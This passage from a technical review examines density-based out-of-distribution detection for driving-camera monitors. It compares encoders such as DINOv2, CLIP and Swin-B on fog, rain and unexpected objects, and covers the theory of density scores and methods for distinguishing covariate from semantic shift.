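| CLIP RN50x64 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| DINOv2 ViT-G/14 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.46 |

For CLIP and DINOv2, the flow does worse than average similarity on this dataset. On CLIP features of real rain, the one-class SVM has an FPR95 of 0.14, better than the flow with any encoder in the results table. Keser and colleagues conclude that simple ways of modelling the features are enough for "astonishingly high accuracy". This is fair for some combinations of encoder and method, but their best encoder, Swin-B, needs the flow. With similarity to the mean, it accepts 82% of the images with inserted objects.

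The SVM may have had an unfair disadvantage. Keser and colleagues chose its settings by the highest average score on the training images, but the scale of that score changes with the settings, so a setting that produces larger numbers can be chosen even if it doesn't describe the data better.

### Why DINOv2 is weak at detecting fog

DINOv2 usually transfers very well to other tasks, but its largest version accepts 54% of images with dense fog, while the older DINO with a ViT-B/8 encoder accepts only 9%. The result is more surprising because DINOv2's pretraining data included both Cityscapes and ACDC.

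A likely explanation is that DINOv2 represents a foggy street and the same street in clear weather almost identically. *The Constant Eye* (2026) found something similar when it compared the features that DINOv3, a later encoder in the same series, produced for one driving scene in several visual styles. The features preserved the scene's layout across the styles with little distortion. The paper aimed to make driving software more robust, and stable features are a strength for that purpose.

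If DINOv2 behaves the same way, no density model can fully make up for it, because the density model receives only the features and cannot recover what the encoder removes from the image. If fog moved each of 100 independent features by a tenth of its normal spread, the best possible detector would have an AUROC of about 0.76. If fog moved them by a hundredth, the AUROC would be about 0.53.

Pretraining on the test images may also have made the problem worse. DINOv2 was trained on foggy, snowy and night-time driving images from ACDC, so it could have learned that the weather can change while the scene stays the same. Keser and colleagues discuss the overlap only as a possible unfair advantage and note that their best results come from other encoders.

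### Comparison with other detectors

Keser and colleagues compared their monitor with seven existing methods, all applied to a DeepLabV3+ segmentation network with a ResNet-50, trained on Cityscapes. A segmentation network assigns a class such as "road" or "car" to every pixel. GradNorm scores an image by the size of the network's gradients, and the energy and nearest-neighbour (KNN) scores work much as they do for a classifier. The table gives AUROCs.

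| Detector | Lost and Found | Inserted objects | Dense fog | Artificial rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation network, GradNorm | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Segmentation network, energy | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Segmentation network, KNN | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| ImageNet ResNet-50, Gaussian mixture | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| CLIP ResNet-50, Gaussian mixture | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
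| ImageNet Swin-B, flow | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Grounding DINO Swin-B, flow | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

GradNorm is nearly perfect on fog and rain, but slightly worse than guessing on inserted objects. It would be a good choice for a camera that only had to detect bad weather. Its mean AUROC over the four sets is a respectable 0.81, so the average alone could be misleading.

The comparison doesn't show that density models are better than the other scores in general. The density models use features from encoders pretrained on far more varied data, while the existing methods use a network trained for one task on Cityscapes. KNN can be applied to any encoder's features, and it might do much better on CLIP's. The energy score was also designed for a network that labels a whole image. A segmentation network produces outputs for every pixel, and a small pallet hardly changes their average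 over the image.

The ImageNet encoders are a fairer comparison because they use the same type of network and the same density models as the foundation models. With a Gaussian mixture, CLIP's ResNet-50 is better than the ImageNet version at detecting objects but worse at detecting fog and rain. On dense fog, CLIP's FPR95 is 0.47, compared with 0.28 for ImageNet.

The paper gives conflicting results for a flow fitted to features from CLIP's ResNet-50. The main comparison reports an AUROC of 0.86 and an FPR95 of 0.53 on dense fog, well behind the ImageNet version's 0.93 and 0.25. But the full results in the appendix list 0.86 and 0.53 under the one-class SVM, and give the flow 0.94 and 0.23. The appendix is probably right, which would make the two encoders about equal. Either way, pretraining on web images and captions gave ResNet-50 no clear advantage in detecting fog.

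Grounding DINO's Swin-B outperforms its ImageNet counterpart on all four sets, and on inserted objects it lowers the FPR95 from 0.53 to 0.02. Keser and colleagues attribute such gains to more varied data and training objectives, but their feature extraction may also contribute. They join features from the last three layers of Grounding DINO, which preserves information at several scales, and describe no such step for the ImageNet encoders. Using the same layers from both would separate the effect of the training from that of the extra detail.

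With autoencoders trained on Cityscapes alone, a flow fitted to the compressed codes had an AUROC between 0.42 and 0.68 on Lost and Found and between 0.55 and 0.63 on artificial rain. Much of the detection performance therefore comes from the pretrained encoder, and fitting a density to just any features is not enough.

### Does the monitor need outliers?

Keser and colleagues call their method unsupervised but describe setting its threshold with a few ID and OOD samples. The density models do learn from ID images alone, but a detector tuned this way is a supervised OOD detector, even if it needs far fewer outliers than outlier exposure does. This is easy to fix, and the results above don't depend on those OOD samples because neither FPR95 nor AUROC uses that threshold.

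The choice of encoder is a more serious issue. Combining 19 encoders with five scores gives 95 possible monitors, and Keser and colleagues highlight the encoders that did best on the test outliers. Someone with only Cityscapes images would not have known to prefer Grounding DINO. If they had chosen DINOv2 with a Gaussian mixture, which was equally reasonable beforehand, their FPR95 would have been 0.39 on Lost and Found and 0.73 on dense fog.

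Luck from trying many combinations still does not fully explain the good results. Anyone who had chosen an encoder and a score using only dense fog, a changed condition, would have picked Swin-B with a flow, which also has the lowest FPR95 on new objects, both in Lost and Found and when inserted. However, CLIP was better on real rain.

It is hard to make this choice using ID data instead of outliers. Densities from different encoders aren't comparable, since the features differ in number and scale. Even for a single encoder, the density that fits the ID data best may not be the best detector. Li and colleagues fitted a Gaussian mixture to the features of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K, with one cluster per class and a common covariance matrix. They then gradually replaced that matrix with the identity matrix. As the mixture's fit to the ID features worsened, its AUROC on the new classes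 of ImageNet-OOD rose at every step.

A fitted covariance matrix gives the most weight to directions in which the ID features vary least. If a feature has a standard deviation of 0.1, a deviation of 0.5 lowers the log-density by 12.5 nats, compared with 0.125 nats under the identity matrix. When such a direction is unrelated to new classes, the better fit mostly magnifies noise. That is probably part of what happened here, though other low-variance directions may be the ones that reveal an outlier.

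### Filtering out unfamiliar images

A monitor is useful only if it rejects images that the car's software would get wrong. To test this, Keser and colleagues trained three segmentation networks on Cityscapes and applied them to the Indian Driving Dataset. They then kept only the 75%, 50% or 25% of Indian images with the highest density under the Swin-B flow fitted to Cityscapes.

They measured accuracy by the mean intersection over union (mIoU). The intersection over union for a class is the number of pixels that both the network and the human annotator assign to it, divided by the number that at least one of them assigns to it. The mIoU is the average of this ratio over the classes.

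| Images kept | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | MobileNetV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 43.58% | 45.85% | 34.22% |
| 75% | 44.73% | 46.81% | 35.40% |
| 50% | 46.86% | 48.35% | 36.59% |
| 25% | 49.38% | 50.52% | 38.36% |

All three networks improved at every step, although the density model had no access to them. This is decent evidence that unfamiliar images are harder for the networks. However, the gain is modest given that the system has to reject three quarters of the images to raise the ResNet-50 network's mIoU by 5.8 percentage points.

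The test also doesn't use the monitor as a car would. At the threshold that accepts 95% of Cityscapes images, Swin-B with a flow rejects almost every Indian image, including the most familiar quarter. The test shows the density can rank unfamiliar streets by difficulty, but not that the usual threshold separates safe images from unsafe ones. Some of the gain may come from keeping emptier streets, which are easier to label anywhere. Ranking the images by the segmentation network's own confidence would show whether the density adds anything.

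Keser and colleagues acknowledge that removing the rejected images amounts to assuming a perfect backup driver. A real car would have to stop, hand over control or consult another model, and each option has its own risks.

### How far larger encoders can go

The results for street scenes do not show whether a better encoder would catch nearly everything. Li and colleagues examined this with ImageNet-1K as ID data and 12 encoders of increasing size, using their oracle, a linear classifier trained on both ID and outlier features. The largest encoder was DINOv2 ViT-G/14, which Keser and colleagues also tested.

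Even with foundation-model features and training examples of the same outliers, the oracle classifier had an AUROC below 0.95 on ImageNet-OOD, meaning it misordered more than one in 20 pairs of a familiar and an unfamiliar image. Li and colleagues found that larger encoders reduce this error extremely slowly. The best ordinary score was also far worse than the oracle at every encoder size, and much of the gap again came from irrelevant features.

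The oracle is linear, so the 5% is an estimate for DINOv2 and not a limit on every density model. Swin-B's AUROC of 0.99 on inserted objects is consistent with that estimate because Cityscapes contains one kind of scene from one country, which leaves most of the feature space empty. ImageNet-1K, by contrast, covers 1,000 classes, and many of the 637 new classes probably lie close to one of them. A monitor for a robot that works in homes, shops and streets would face a task more like the ImageNet one.

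Other groups have applied the same basic method to different data. *Safeguarding AI in Medical Imaging* (2025) fits a Real-NVP flow with four coupling layers to the normalised features of a ResNet-18, a much smaller encoder, to detect unfamiliar medical images. *GeoFlowVLM* (2026) fits a single flow to a frozen encoder's features of web images and their captions. Its image density separated held-out web images from outliers about as well as REPVLM, an earlier method that models images and captions separately. Neither experiment tests street scenes, so they support the general approach but don't show how well it detects pallets or fog.

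## Is a density score free of assumptions about outliers?

A density score implicitly treats outliers as uniformly spread, even though fitting a density to features requires no outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that a perfect density model ranks images exactly as an ideal supervised detector trained on uniform outliers would, where the ideal detector uses the ratio $p_{\text{in}}/p_{\text{out}}$. *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection* (2020) credits the idea to a 2005 paper by Steinwart and colleagues, and notes that older methods such as the one-class SVM also treat outliers as uniformly spread.

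### The smallest region that holds the ID data

A density detector accepts the region $A$ where $p(x)$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) describes finding such a region as equivalent to finding the smallest one that holds a given share of the ID data. To see why, take any other region $B$ with at least as much ID probability as $A$. The part that $B$ adds must hold at least as much probability as the part it leaves out, so

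$$\tau\,\text{vol}(A\setminus B)\le P(A\setminus B)\le P(B\setminus A)\le \tau\,\text{vol}(B\setminus A).$$

The outer inequalities hold because the density is above $\tau$ everywhere in $A$ and at most $\tau$ everywhere else. The volume of $B$ is therefore at least that of $A$. The probability that a uniform outlier falls in a region is proportional to the region's volume, so no detector with the same false alarm rate accepts fewer uniform outliers than the density detector.

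Suppose the ID data follow $N(0,1)$ and inputs can lie anywhere between $-10$ and $10$. With its threshold set to accept 95% of ID inputs, the density detector accepts everything from $-1.96$ to $1.96$, which is 19.6% of the range. A one-sided detector that accepts everything below 1.645 has the same false alarm rate but accepts 58.2% of outliers drawn uniformly from the range.

The order reverses when the outliers follow $N(2,1)$, an example that Li and colleagues use. The density detector accepts 48% of these outliers, and the one-sided detector accepts 36%.

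The AUROCs can be worked out by hand. The density score puts a random pair in the right order when $|x_{\text{in}}|<|x_{\text{out}}|$, which happens when $x_{\text{out}}-x_{\text{in}}$ and $x_{\text{out}}+x_{\text{in}}$ have the same sign. The difference and the sum are independent, and both follow a normal distribution with mean 2 and variance 2. Each is positive with probability $\Phi(2/\sqrt2)=0.921$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of $N(0,1)$. Hence

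$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{density}}=0.921^2+0.079^2=0.855.$$

The logarithm of the likelihood ratio $p_{\text{in}}/p_{\text{out}}$ is $2-2x$, so the ideal detector ranks inputs by $x$ from low to high. It orders an inlier and an outlier correctly whenever the outlier has the larger $x$, and its AUROC is 0.921.

Li and colleagues point out that a wrong density can do better here than the true one. If the model is $N(\mu,1)$, its AUROC approaches its maximum as $\mu$ goes to $-\infty$, where the model no longer describes the ID data at all. Most of the gain is already present at $\mu=-3$, where the AUROC is 0.921.

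However, this requires knowing which side the outliers will be on. If they follow $N(-2,1)$ instead, the model with $\mu=-3$ has an AUROC of 0.08, while the true density still has 0.855. If outliers are equally common on both sides, then $p_{\text{out}}/p_{\text{in}}$ is proportional to $\cosh(2x)$, which rises with $|x|$, so no detector can beat the density score. More generally, the density score is ideal whenever the ratio of outliers to ID inputs rises steadily as the ID density falls, as it does both in this case and with uniform outliers.

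### Changing the coordinates

Whether outliers are evenly spread also depends on the coordinates used to describe the inputs. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) proposes that, with unlimited data and a perfect model, an invertible change of coordinates should not change which inputs are outliers. For example, a scene is just as unusual however the camera encodes it. Density scores violate this principle because such a change can alter which inputs they mark as outliers.

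With ID data from $N(0,1)$, the map $u=\Phi(x)$ sends every input to a number between 0 and 1. Its slope at $x$ is the normal density $\varphi(x)$, so the change-of-variables formula gives the new density

$$p_U(u)=\frac{\varphi(x)}{\varphi(x)}=1.$$

Before the map $u=\Phi(x)$, the density at $x=0$ was about 3,000 times that at $x=4$. Afterwards every point has density 1, so the density score has an AUROC of 0.5 against any outliers. The typicality test also fails, because every log-density equals the average. Yet the map loses no information, since $x=\Phi^{-1}(u)$ recovers each input exactly.

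The likelihood ratio doesn't have this problem. The stretching factor appears in both densities and cancels, so the ideal detector for outliers from $N(2,1)$ still has an AUROC of 0.921.

Le Lan and Dinh extend the argument to any number of dimensions. They show that transforming a single coordinate can give each point almost any density chosen in advance. In two or more dimensions, another transformation can swap the densities of an ordinary point and an outlier while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. Training an encoder so that its features follow a standard Gaussian therefore doesn't determine which images have low density.

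In one example, an image consists almost entirely of black pixels in many slightly different shades, with about one white pixel in 1,000 and one dark grey pixel in 10,000. Most people would pick out the white pixels as the outliers. But the black shades occupy 1,000 times as much colour space as the white ones, so black and white have the same density and only the grey pixels have a lower one. Flagging grey is defensible because it is the rarest colour, but it is harder to defend treating white as no more unusual than black.

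Ordinary image processing can also change densities a lot. Cameras commonly store roughly the square root of a pixel's light intensity. If $v$ is the stored value and $v^2$ the intensity, the density of $v$ is $2v$ times the density of the intensity. Switching from intensities to stored values therefore raises the log density of a bright image with $v=0.8$ throughout by one bit per value relative to a darker one with $v=0.4$. For an image the size of those in CIFAR-10, the difference is 3,072 bits, nearly as much as the 3,300 bits by which Glow's log density for house numbers exceeded its log density for CIFAR-10 images.

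The objection has limits. Rotating the coordinates or changing their units doesn't affect the ranking, because it multiplies every density by the same constant. Le Lan and Dinh also acknowledge that people rarely design features to defeat a density model. And they assume that the ID density is above zero everywhere. If an outlier could never occur among ID inputs, as Zhang and colleagues argue for house numbers, its true density is zero in any coordinates. Le Lan and Dinh reply that even slight Gaussian noise in the data would make every density positive. That is correct, but many outliers would still have densities so small that only an extreme change of coordinates could hide them.

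### What an encoder decides

An encoder changes the coordinates much more than a camera's brightness setting does. It stretches some differences between images, compresses others and discards some. The choice of encoder therefore determines which differences can affect the density.

Bhuyan (2026), in *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models for Multi-Encoder Out-of-Distribution Detection*, fitted the same kind of density model, a diffusion model, to CIFAR-10 features from three encoders. The table gives the AUROCs.

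| Encoder | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Damaged images (CIFAR-10-C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.977 | 0.841 | 0.907 |
| DINOv2 ViT-B/14 | 0.859 | 0.963 | 0.568 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.762 | 0.770 | 0.981 |

Each encoder is best at one task. With DINOv2, the density detects new classes very well but barely detects damage, while ResNet-50 has nearly the opposite strengths. None of these density models was trained on outliers, but choosing the encoder still requires their builders to decide which differences matter.

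Bhuyan trained a second set of models on features that were not rescaled to a common mean and spread. An exact density would rank images identically with or without this rescaling, but for ResNet-50, the AUROC on CIFAR-100 was 0.770 with rescaling and 0.697 without it. Some of the variation in such experiments therefore comes from errors in the fitted density. The differences between CLIP, DINOv2 and ResNet-50 are much larger, so these errors don't undermine the comparison between those encoders.

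Li and colleagues describe a case where even an exact density would base outlier scores on the wrong differences. The ID data show 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 of cat, with equal numbers of dogs and cats overall. A model of how often each breed occurs gives a typical dog breed one hundredth of the probability of a cat breed. Every dog then looks more like an outlier than any cat, although the builders only wanted to detect other animals and objects. They would do better with a representation that distinguishes dogs from cats but ignores breed, while someone looking for unfamiliar breeds would need one that also distinguishes breeds.

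### When a better density detects worse

Fitting the ID data more accurately may not improve detection if the chosen features spread outliers in the wrong way. For example, Li and colleagues fitted a Gaussian mixture to ResNet-50 features, and its AUROC on new classes rose steadily as they made its covariance matrix, and therefore its fit, less accurate.

They also trained Real-NVP flows of several sizes on the pixels of CelebA portraits and used them to detect CIFAR-10 images. The flows with the worst fit detected poorly, but a better fit helped only up to a point. Beyond that point, flows that gave new portraits a higher density had a lower AUROC.

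The Diffusion Transformer, a diffusion model trained on ImageNet-1K, generates convincing photographs of the classes it was trained on, but Li and colleagues found that it wasn't a reliable outlier detector. They used its training loss as the score, which measures how well the model removes added noise and which approximates a bound on the log-density. The score worked reasonably well on iNaturalist's wildlife photographs but failed badly on textures. When they added noise to texture images, the model often reconstructed them accurately, although it had never trained on that dataset.

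Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) report the opposite pattern in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*. They trained diffusion models on DINOv2 features of ImageNet-1K, varying the number of layers, learning rate and training length. The models that better fit held-out in-distribution features detected outliers more accurately.

These results are compatible because the two groups made the fit worse in different ways. Ding and colleagues compared models that had learned the same features, some better than others. Li and colleagues deliberately replaced the covariance matrix, which changed how much each direction in feature space counted. The encoders also differed. The Gaussian mixture is a counterexample to Ding and colleagues' conclusion that the conflict between fit and detection doesn't occur in feature space. But Li and colleagues'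 results don't mean that builders should prefer a badly trained density model, because builders can't tell which errors would help without outliers.

### Is a uniform reference a reasonable default?

There is a good argument for the density score when little is known about future outliers. Suppose the builders assume only that the density of outliers never exceeds some limit $c$. A region of volume $V$ can then contain at most a fraction $cV$ of them. The density detector accepts the smallest region for a given false alarm rate, so it minimizes the fraction of outliers accepted in the worst case. In the one-dimensional example with $c=0.1$, it accepts at most 39% of outliers, while the one-sided detector could accept all of them.

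This assumption is much weaker than assuming uniform outliers, but it still depends on the coordinates. If an encoder maps foggy streets to almost the same features as clear ones, the foggy images are concentrated in a small region that the detector accepts, so the guarantee is useless for detecting fog.

The default has worked well with suitable features, as in Keser and colleagues' monitor for street scenes and Ding and colleagues' tests on ImageNet-1K. Ding and colleagues compared their diffusion density with the nearest-neighbour score (KNN) and with Residual, which measures how much of a feature vector lies outside the main directions of the ID features. The table gives AUROCs averaged over four sets of outliers. MAE is an encoder trained to fill in hidden parts of images.

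| Encoder | KNN | Residual | Diffusion density |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 0.666 | 0.655 | 0.638 |
| DINO | 0.873 | 0.900 | 0.872 |
| DINOv2 | 0.931 | 0.922 | 0.932 |

Replacing MAE with DINOv2 raised the density score's AUROC by 0.29, while the three scores never differed by more than 0.03 on the same encoder. On iNaturalist, the density score had an AUROC of 0.41 with MAE features, which is worse than guessing. It did best on a vision transformer trained with class labels, where it reached 0.952 and clearly beat the other two scores. On five other encoders trained with labels, it came last of the three. Ding and colleagues have shown that density scores can compete with other methods, but not that they do so on most encoders.

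*Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) compares two detectors across 59 pairings of encoder and task, in vision and language. One fits a single Gaussian to all the in-distribution features. The other, ReSCOPED, uses a small diffusion model to measure the slope and curvature of the log-density around each input. The better detector varied by dataset with weaker encoders, but with the largest encoders both did well, and almost equally so. On CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, ReSCOPED reached an AUROC of 0.943 with features from a large DINOv3 encoder.

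This helps anyone choosing a density model, but it doesn't answer Le Lan and Dinh's argument. If two very different scores give similar results on the same features, the features largely determine what the detector finds. The vision tests also used new classes and other datasets, not fog or damage, and Bhuyan's results for DINOv2 show that features can be excellent for new classes and nearly useless for damaged images. The claim to need no outliers also has a small exception, because Barkley and colleagues chose ReSCOPED's noise level by testing how well it separated house numbers from CelebA portraits.

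Combining encoders weakens the assumption, because an outlier then has to look unusual to only one of them. Bhuyan converts each encoder's density into the share of held-out ID images with a density at least as low, and uses the smallest share as the score. With CLIP, DINOv2 and ResNet-50 together, the AUROC was at least 0.94 on house numbers, CIFAR-100, textures and damaged images. However, each encoder needs a stricter threshold when they are combined. If the three were independent, each could reject only about 1.7% of ID images to keep the total at 5%.

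Builders can also check for blind spots before choosing an encoder. Bhuyan added blur and noise to ID images and measured how far the average log-density fell. Ranking the six density models by the size of this fall gave exactly the same order as ranking them by AUROC on CIFAR-10-C. Some agreement is expected, since CIFAR-10-C also contains blur and noise, and the damaged copies are in effect artificial outliers. For the driving camera, the same check with artificial fog could rule out an encoder that is insensitive to fog, but it couldn't establish that the encoder would represent an unforeseen object differently from the road.

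## Can a detector say which kind of shift has occurred?

After rejecting a frame, the car must still choose how to respond. In fog it should slow down and rely more on radar, but if a pallet is in the lane it should brake or steer around the pallet. A density score can't always distinguish these cases. Suppose an encoder produces two features that follow independent standard normal distributions on ordinary streets. Dense fog shifts the features to (3, 0), and a pallet shifts them to (0, 3). The log-density depends only on the squared distance from the origin, which is 9 in both cases, so both frames receive the same score.

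Zhang and colleagues proved that some outliers have the same distribution of scores as ID data. Jaziri and colleagues extend the proof to show that, for almost any single score, two different shifts can both have the same score distribution as ID data. A detector using that score would miss both shifts, so the result doesn't show that it would confuse shifts it detects. The proof also applies to a list of scores, unless the list completely identifies the image. Using more scores therefore reduces the number of shifts that look alike but doesn't eliminate them.

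### One score for each shift

Tian, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection and Calibration of Out-of-Distribution Data*, derive two scores from an ordinary classifier, one for covariate shift and one for semantic shift, which they call concept shift. The logit for class $k$ is the inner product of the feature vector $f$ and a weight vector $w_k$. If $\phi_k$ is the angle between them,

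$$z_k=\lVert f\rVert\,\lVert w_k\rVert\cos\phi_k.$$

Their starting point is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a uniform distribution $u$ over the $K$ classes and the classifier's probabilities $p$, which is small when the classifier is unsure. It always lies between $S-\log K$ and $S$, where $S$ is the highest logit minus the average logit. Since every logit contains the factor $\lVert f\rVert$, $S$ is a product:

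$$S(x)=\underbrace{\lVert f\rVert}_{S_{\text{cov}}}\times\underbrace{\Big(\max_k\lVert w_k\rVert\cos\phi_k-\frac1K\sum_{k}\lVert w_k\rVert\cos\phi_k\Big)}_{S_{\text{sem}}}.$$

The covariate score is the length of the feature vector, and the semantic score measures how clearly the vector points towards one class. The combined score $S$ is their product. In an example with three classes, the weight vectors have length 1 and point 120 degrees apart, so their cosines with any feature vector add up to zero. A clear picture of a car has a feature vector of length 10 pointing straight at "car", which gives $S=10\times1=10$. In fog the vector keeps its direction but shrinks to length 4, so $S=4\times1=4$. A pallet's vector has length 8 and points halfway between two classes, so $S=8\times0.5=4$. The fog and the pallet have the same combined score but different covariate and semantic scores.

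Tian and colleagues expect noise and similar damage to weaken a network's activations, which shortens the feature vector. In a network they reduced to three features, noisy CIFAR-10 images did gather near the origin. But the algebra shows only that $S$ is a product, so experiments must test whether each factor responds to its own kind of shift.

An ordinary network can lower its training loss by lengthening all its feature vectors, which makes their length less informative. Tian and colleagues therefore add two learned functions, $\alpha(f)$ between 0 and 1 and $\beta(f)$ above 0, and compute the logits as

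$$z_k=\frac{\lVert f\rVert+\beta(f)}{\alpha(f)}\,\lVert w_k\rVert\cos\phi_k.$$

The network can now become more confident by changing $\alpha$ or $\beta$, which leaves the length and direction of $f$ freer to vary with the image. Without $\beta$, this is a version of Generalized ODIN. The table gives AUROCs for a network trained on CIFAR-10 without outlier data.

| Test images | Shift | $S_{\text{cov}}$ | $S_{\text{sem}}$ | Product |
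|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Semantic | 0.891 | 0.913 | 0.923 |
| Damaged CIFAR-10 images | Covariate | 0.768 | 0.738 | 0.780 |
| House numbers | Both | 0.994 | 0.984 | 0.995 |

Each score is better on its own kind of shift, but only by two or three percentage points. The difference is larger for a network trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on CIFAR-10, where the semantic score reached 0.80 and the covariate score 0.61. The results also depend on the type of damage. The covariate score did better on the strongest motion blur, at 0.91 compared with 0.82, but the semantic score did better on the mildest shot noise (the grain of a photograph taken in poor light), at 0.69 compared with 0.65.

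Tian and colleagues also sorted the CIFAR-100 classes into ten groups by how similar their names were to the CIFAR-10 class names. The semantic score's AUROC rose from 0.88 for the most similar group to 0.95 for the least similar. The covariate score's AUROC also rose, from 0.79 to 0.91, although all the images came from the same collection.

They acknowledge that the two shifts almost always occur together in images, since noise also makes the class harder to recognise. Their experiments compare shifted images only with ID images, not with images showing the other kind of shift. The product of the factors is a good detector, but there is little evidence that a car could use the separate factors to distinguish fog from a pallet.

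### Recording several statistics during denoising

Jaziri and colleagues collect many more numbers per image. Their method, DISC, trains a diffusion model on ID images. For a new image $x$, it adds noise of strength $\sigma$ to get $x_\sigma$, lets the model remove the noise, and measures the difference between the noisy image and the model's output $D_\sigma(x_\sigma)$ in several ways:

$$\phi_\sigma^{(m)}(x)=d^{(m)}\big(x_\sigma,\,D_\sigma(x_\sigma)\big).$$

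The measures $d^{(m)}$ include squared pixel error, similarity of local structure, distance in the features of a pretrained network, and differences in texture and spatial frequency. With $M$ measures and $N$ noise levels, every image becomes a vector of $MN$ numbers. The measures are sensitive to different changes. With a model trained on butterflies, for example, structural similarity separated mirrored and partly blacked-out butterflies from ordinary ones, while the pretrained network's features separated CIFAR images more clearly.

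For ordinary detection, Jaziri and colleagues used an isolation forest, a standard anomaly detector, trained only on the vectors of ID images. To identify the kind of shift, they used either K-means, which groups similar vectors into a fixed number of clusters, or a small neural network trained on labelled examples of each kind. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, the outliers were adversarial images, mirrored images, images with a fifth of their pixels blacked out, butterflies and handwritten digits. With ImageNet as ID data, the outliers were three ImageNet variants, CIFAR-10 and the handwritten digits. The table gives the share of images assigned to the right set. Guessing among five equal sets would give 20%.

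| Information used | CIFAR-10, clusters | CIFAR-10, labelled examples | ImageNet, clusters | ImageNet, labelled examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis score | 49% | 50% | 19% | 19% |
| All the existing scores together | 49% | 71% | 23% | 34% |
| Diffusion model, squared error only | 40% | 38% | 33% | 39% |
| DISC | 51% | 71% | 48% | 62% |

On CIFAR-10, a list of existing detector scores did as well as DISC when labelled examples were available, so the improvement there came from using several numbers, not from the diffusion model. On ImageNet, DISC did far better than the list. As a detector, DISC had an average AUROC of 0.83 on CIFAR-10, slightly below the Mahalanobis score's 0.84, and 0.74 on ImageNet, where the best classifier-based score had 0.65. DISC is slower because each image has to pass through the diffusion model at several noise levels.

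The more accurate version needs labelled examples of every kind of shift, so it has the same weakness as a supervised detector. If trained on fog, rain and pallets, it would have to assign a fallen tree to one of those three. K-means doesn't need labels, but someone has to collect a batch of shifted images, decide how many kinds of shift it contains and work out which cluster is fog.

The categories are also individual datasets and types of damage rather than semantic and covariate shift. Jaziri and colleagues chose them deliberately, because the right response can differ even within one type of shift. But a network can recognise handwritten digits by their black backgrounds, and doing so is little evidence that it can tell new objects from new weather. A more direct test would be to train the network to separate several semantic shifts from several covariate shifts, then try it on unseen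 shifts of both types.

### Comparing a density with a classifier

Another possibility is to run two detectors that miss different things. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, explain why a density model and a classifier might do so. They divide a text into semantic features $x_s$, which depend on the label $y$, and background features $x_b$, which don't. In a film review, "beautifully" is semantic and "movie" is background. If the two groups are independent, then

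$$p(y|x)\;\propto\;p(x_s|y)\,p(x_b)\,p(y)\;\propto\;p(x_s|y)\,p(y).$$

The background term is the same for every label, so it cancels out of the label probabilities, and an ideal classifier's confidence doesn't change when only the background does. The density $p(x)=p(x_s)\,p(x_b)$ depends on both the semantic features $x_s$ and the background $x_b$.

Arora and colleagues tested this on 14 pairs of English datasets. Their density score was based on the average log-probability per word or word fragment under GPT-2, a language model that they trained further on the ID text. Their classifier-based score was the MSP of RoBERTa, a text classifier of about the same size. They count two pairs as semantic shift, because the test texts belong to new classes, and the other 12 as background shift, which is roughly equivalent to covariate shift in images. The table gives AUROCs for five of the pairs.

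| ID text | OOD text | Shift | Density | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five news topics | Other news topics | Semantic | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| Four kinds of Wikipedia entry | Other kinds of entry | Semantic | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | Business reviews (Yelp) | Background | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | Pairs from other genres (MNLI) | Background | 0.97 | 0.76 |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | Pairs from another source (RTE) | Background | 0.68 | 0.77 |

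The classifier did better on both semantic pairs, and the density model did better on all the background pairs except the last one in the table. This suggests a rough way to tell which kind of shift has occurred. If the density is low but the classifier's confidence is high, the conditions have probably changed. If the density is normal but the classifier's confidence is low, the text may belong to a new class. When both are low, it could be either kind of shift.

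Arora and colleagues did not test such a rule, and the evidence for its semantic half would come from only two pairs of datasets. The pattern also depends on the model. A RoBERTa model three times as large was much better at detecting a background shift from film to business reviews, possibly because it had also learned some background features.

The density model also failed on some artificial test sets. Adding the phrase "and true is true" five times to each example gave an AUROC of 0.20, because language models assign high probability to repetition. Pixel-based densities assign high probability to plain images for a similar reason. On examples that test whether a model understands antonyms, where the two sentences are nearly identical, the AUROC was 0.05. The rule above would class such text as normal unless the classifier was unsure, and the MSP's AUROC on these two sets was only 0.52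 and 0.55.

### Which differences count as semantic?

All of these methods take for granted that a line exists between the two shifts. Viviers and colleagues draw it by spatial frequency, and Arora and colleagues by whether a feature depends on the label. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic or Covariate?*, define it by the training classes. If $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_K$ are the average feature vectors of the ID classes, the semantic space is made up of all the directions in which these averages differ,

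$$\mathcal S=\text{span}\{\mu_1-\mu_2,\;\dots,\;\mu_{K-1}-\mu_K\},$$

and the covariate space is everything perpendicular to it. The definition uses differences between the class centres because a property that all the classes share, such as daylight, doesn't help tell them apart.

A small example shows how a new object can fall entirely within the covariate space. A classifier separates cars from pedestrians using three features, which stand for boxiness, wood grain and haze. Cars are centred at $(2,0,0)$ and pedestrians at $(-2,0,0)$, and each feature varies around its centre with a variance of 1. If both classes are equally common, the ideal classifier uses

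$$\log\frac{p(\text{car}|x)}{p(\text{pedestrian}|x)}=4x_1.$$

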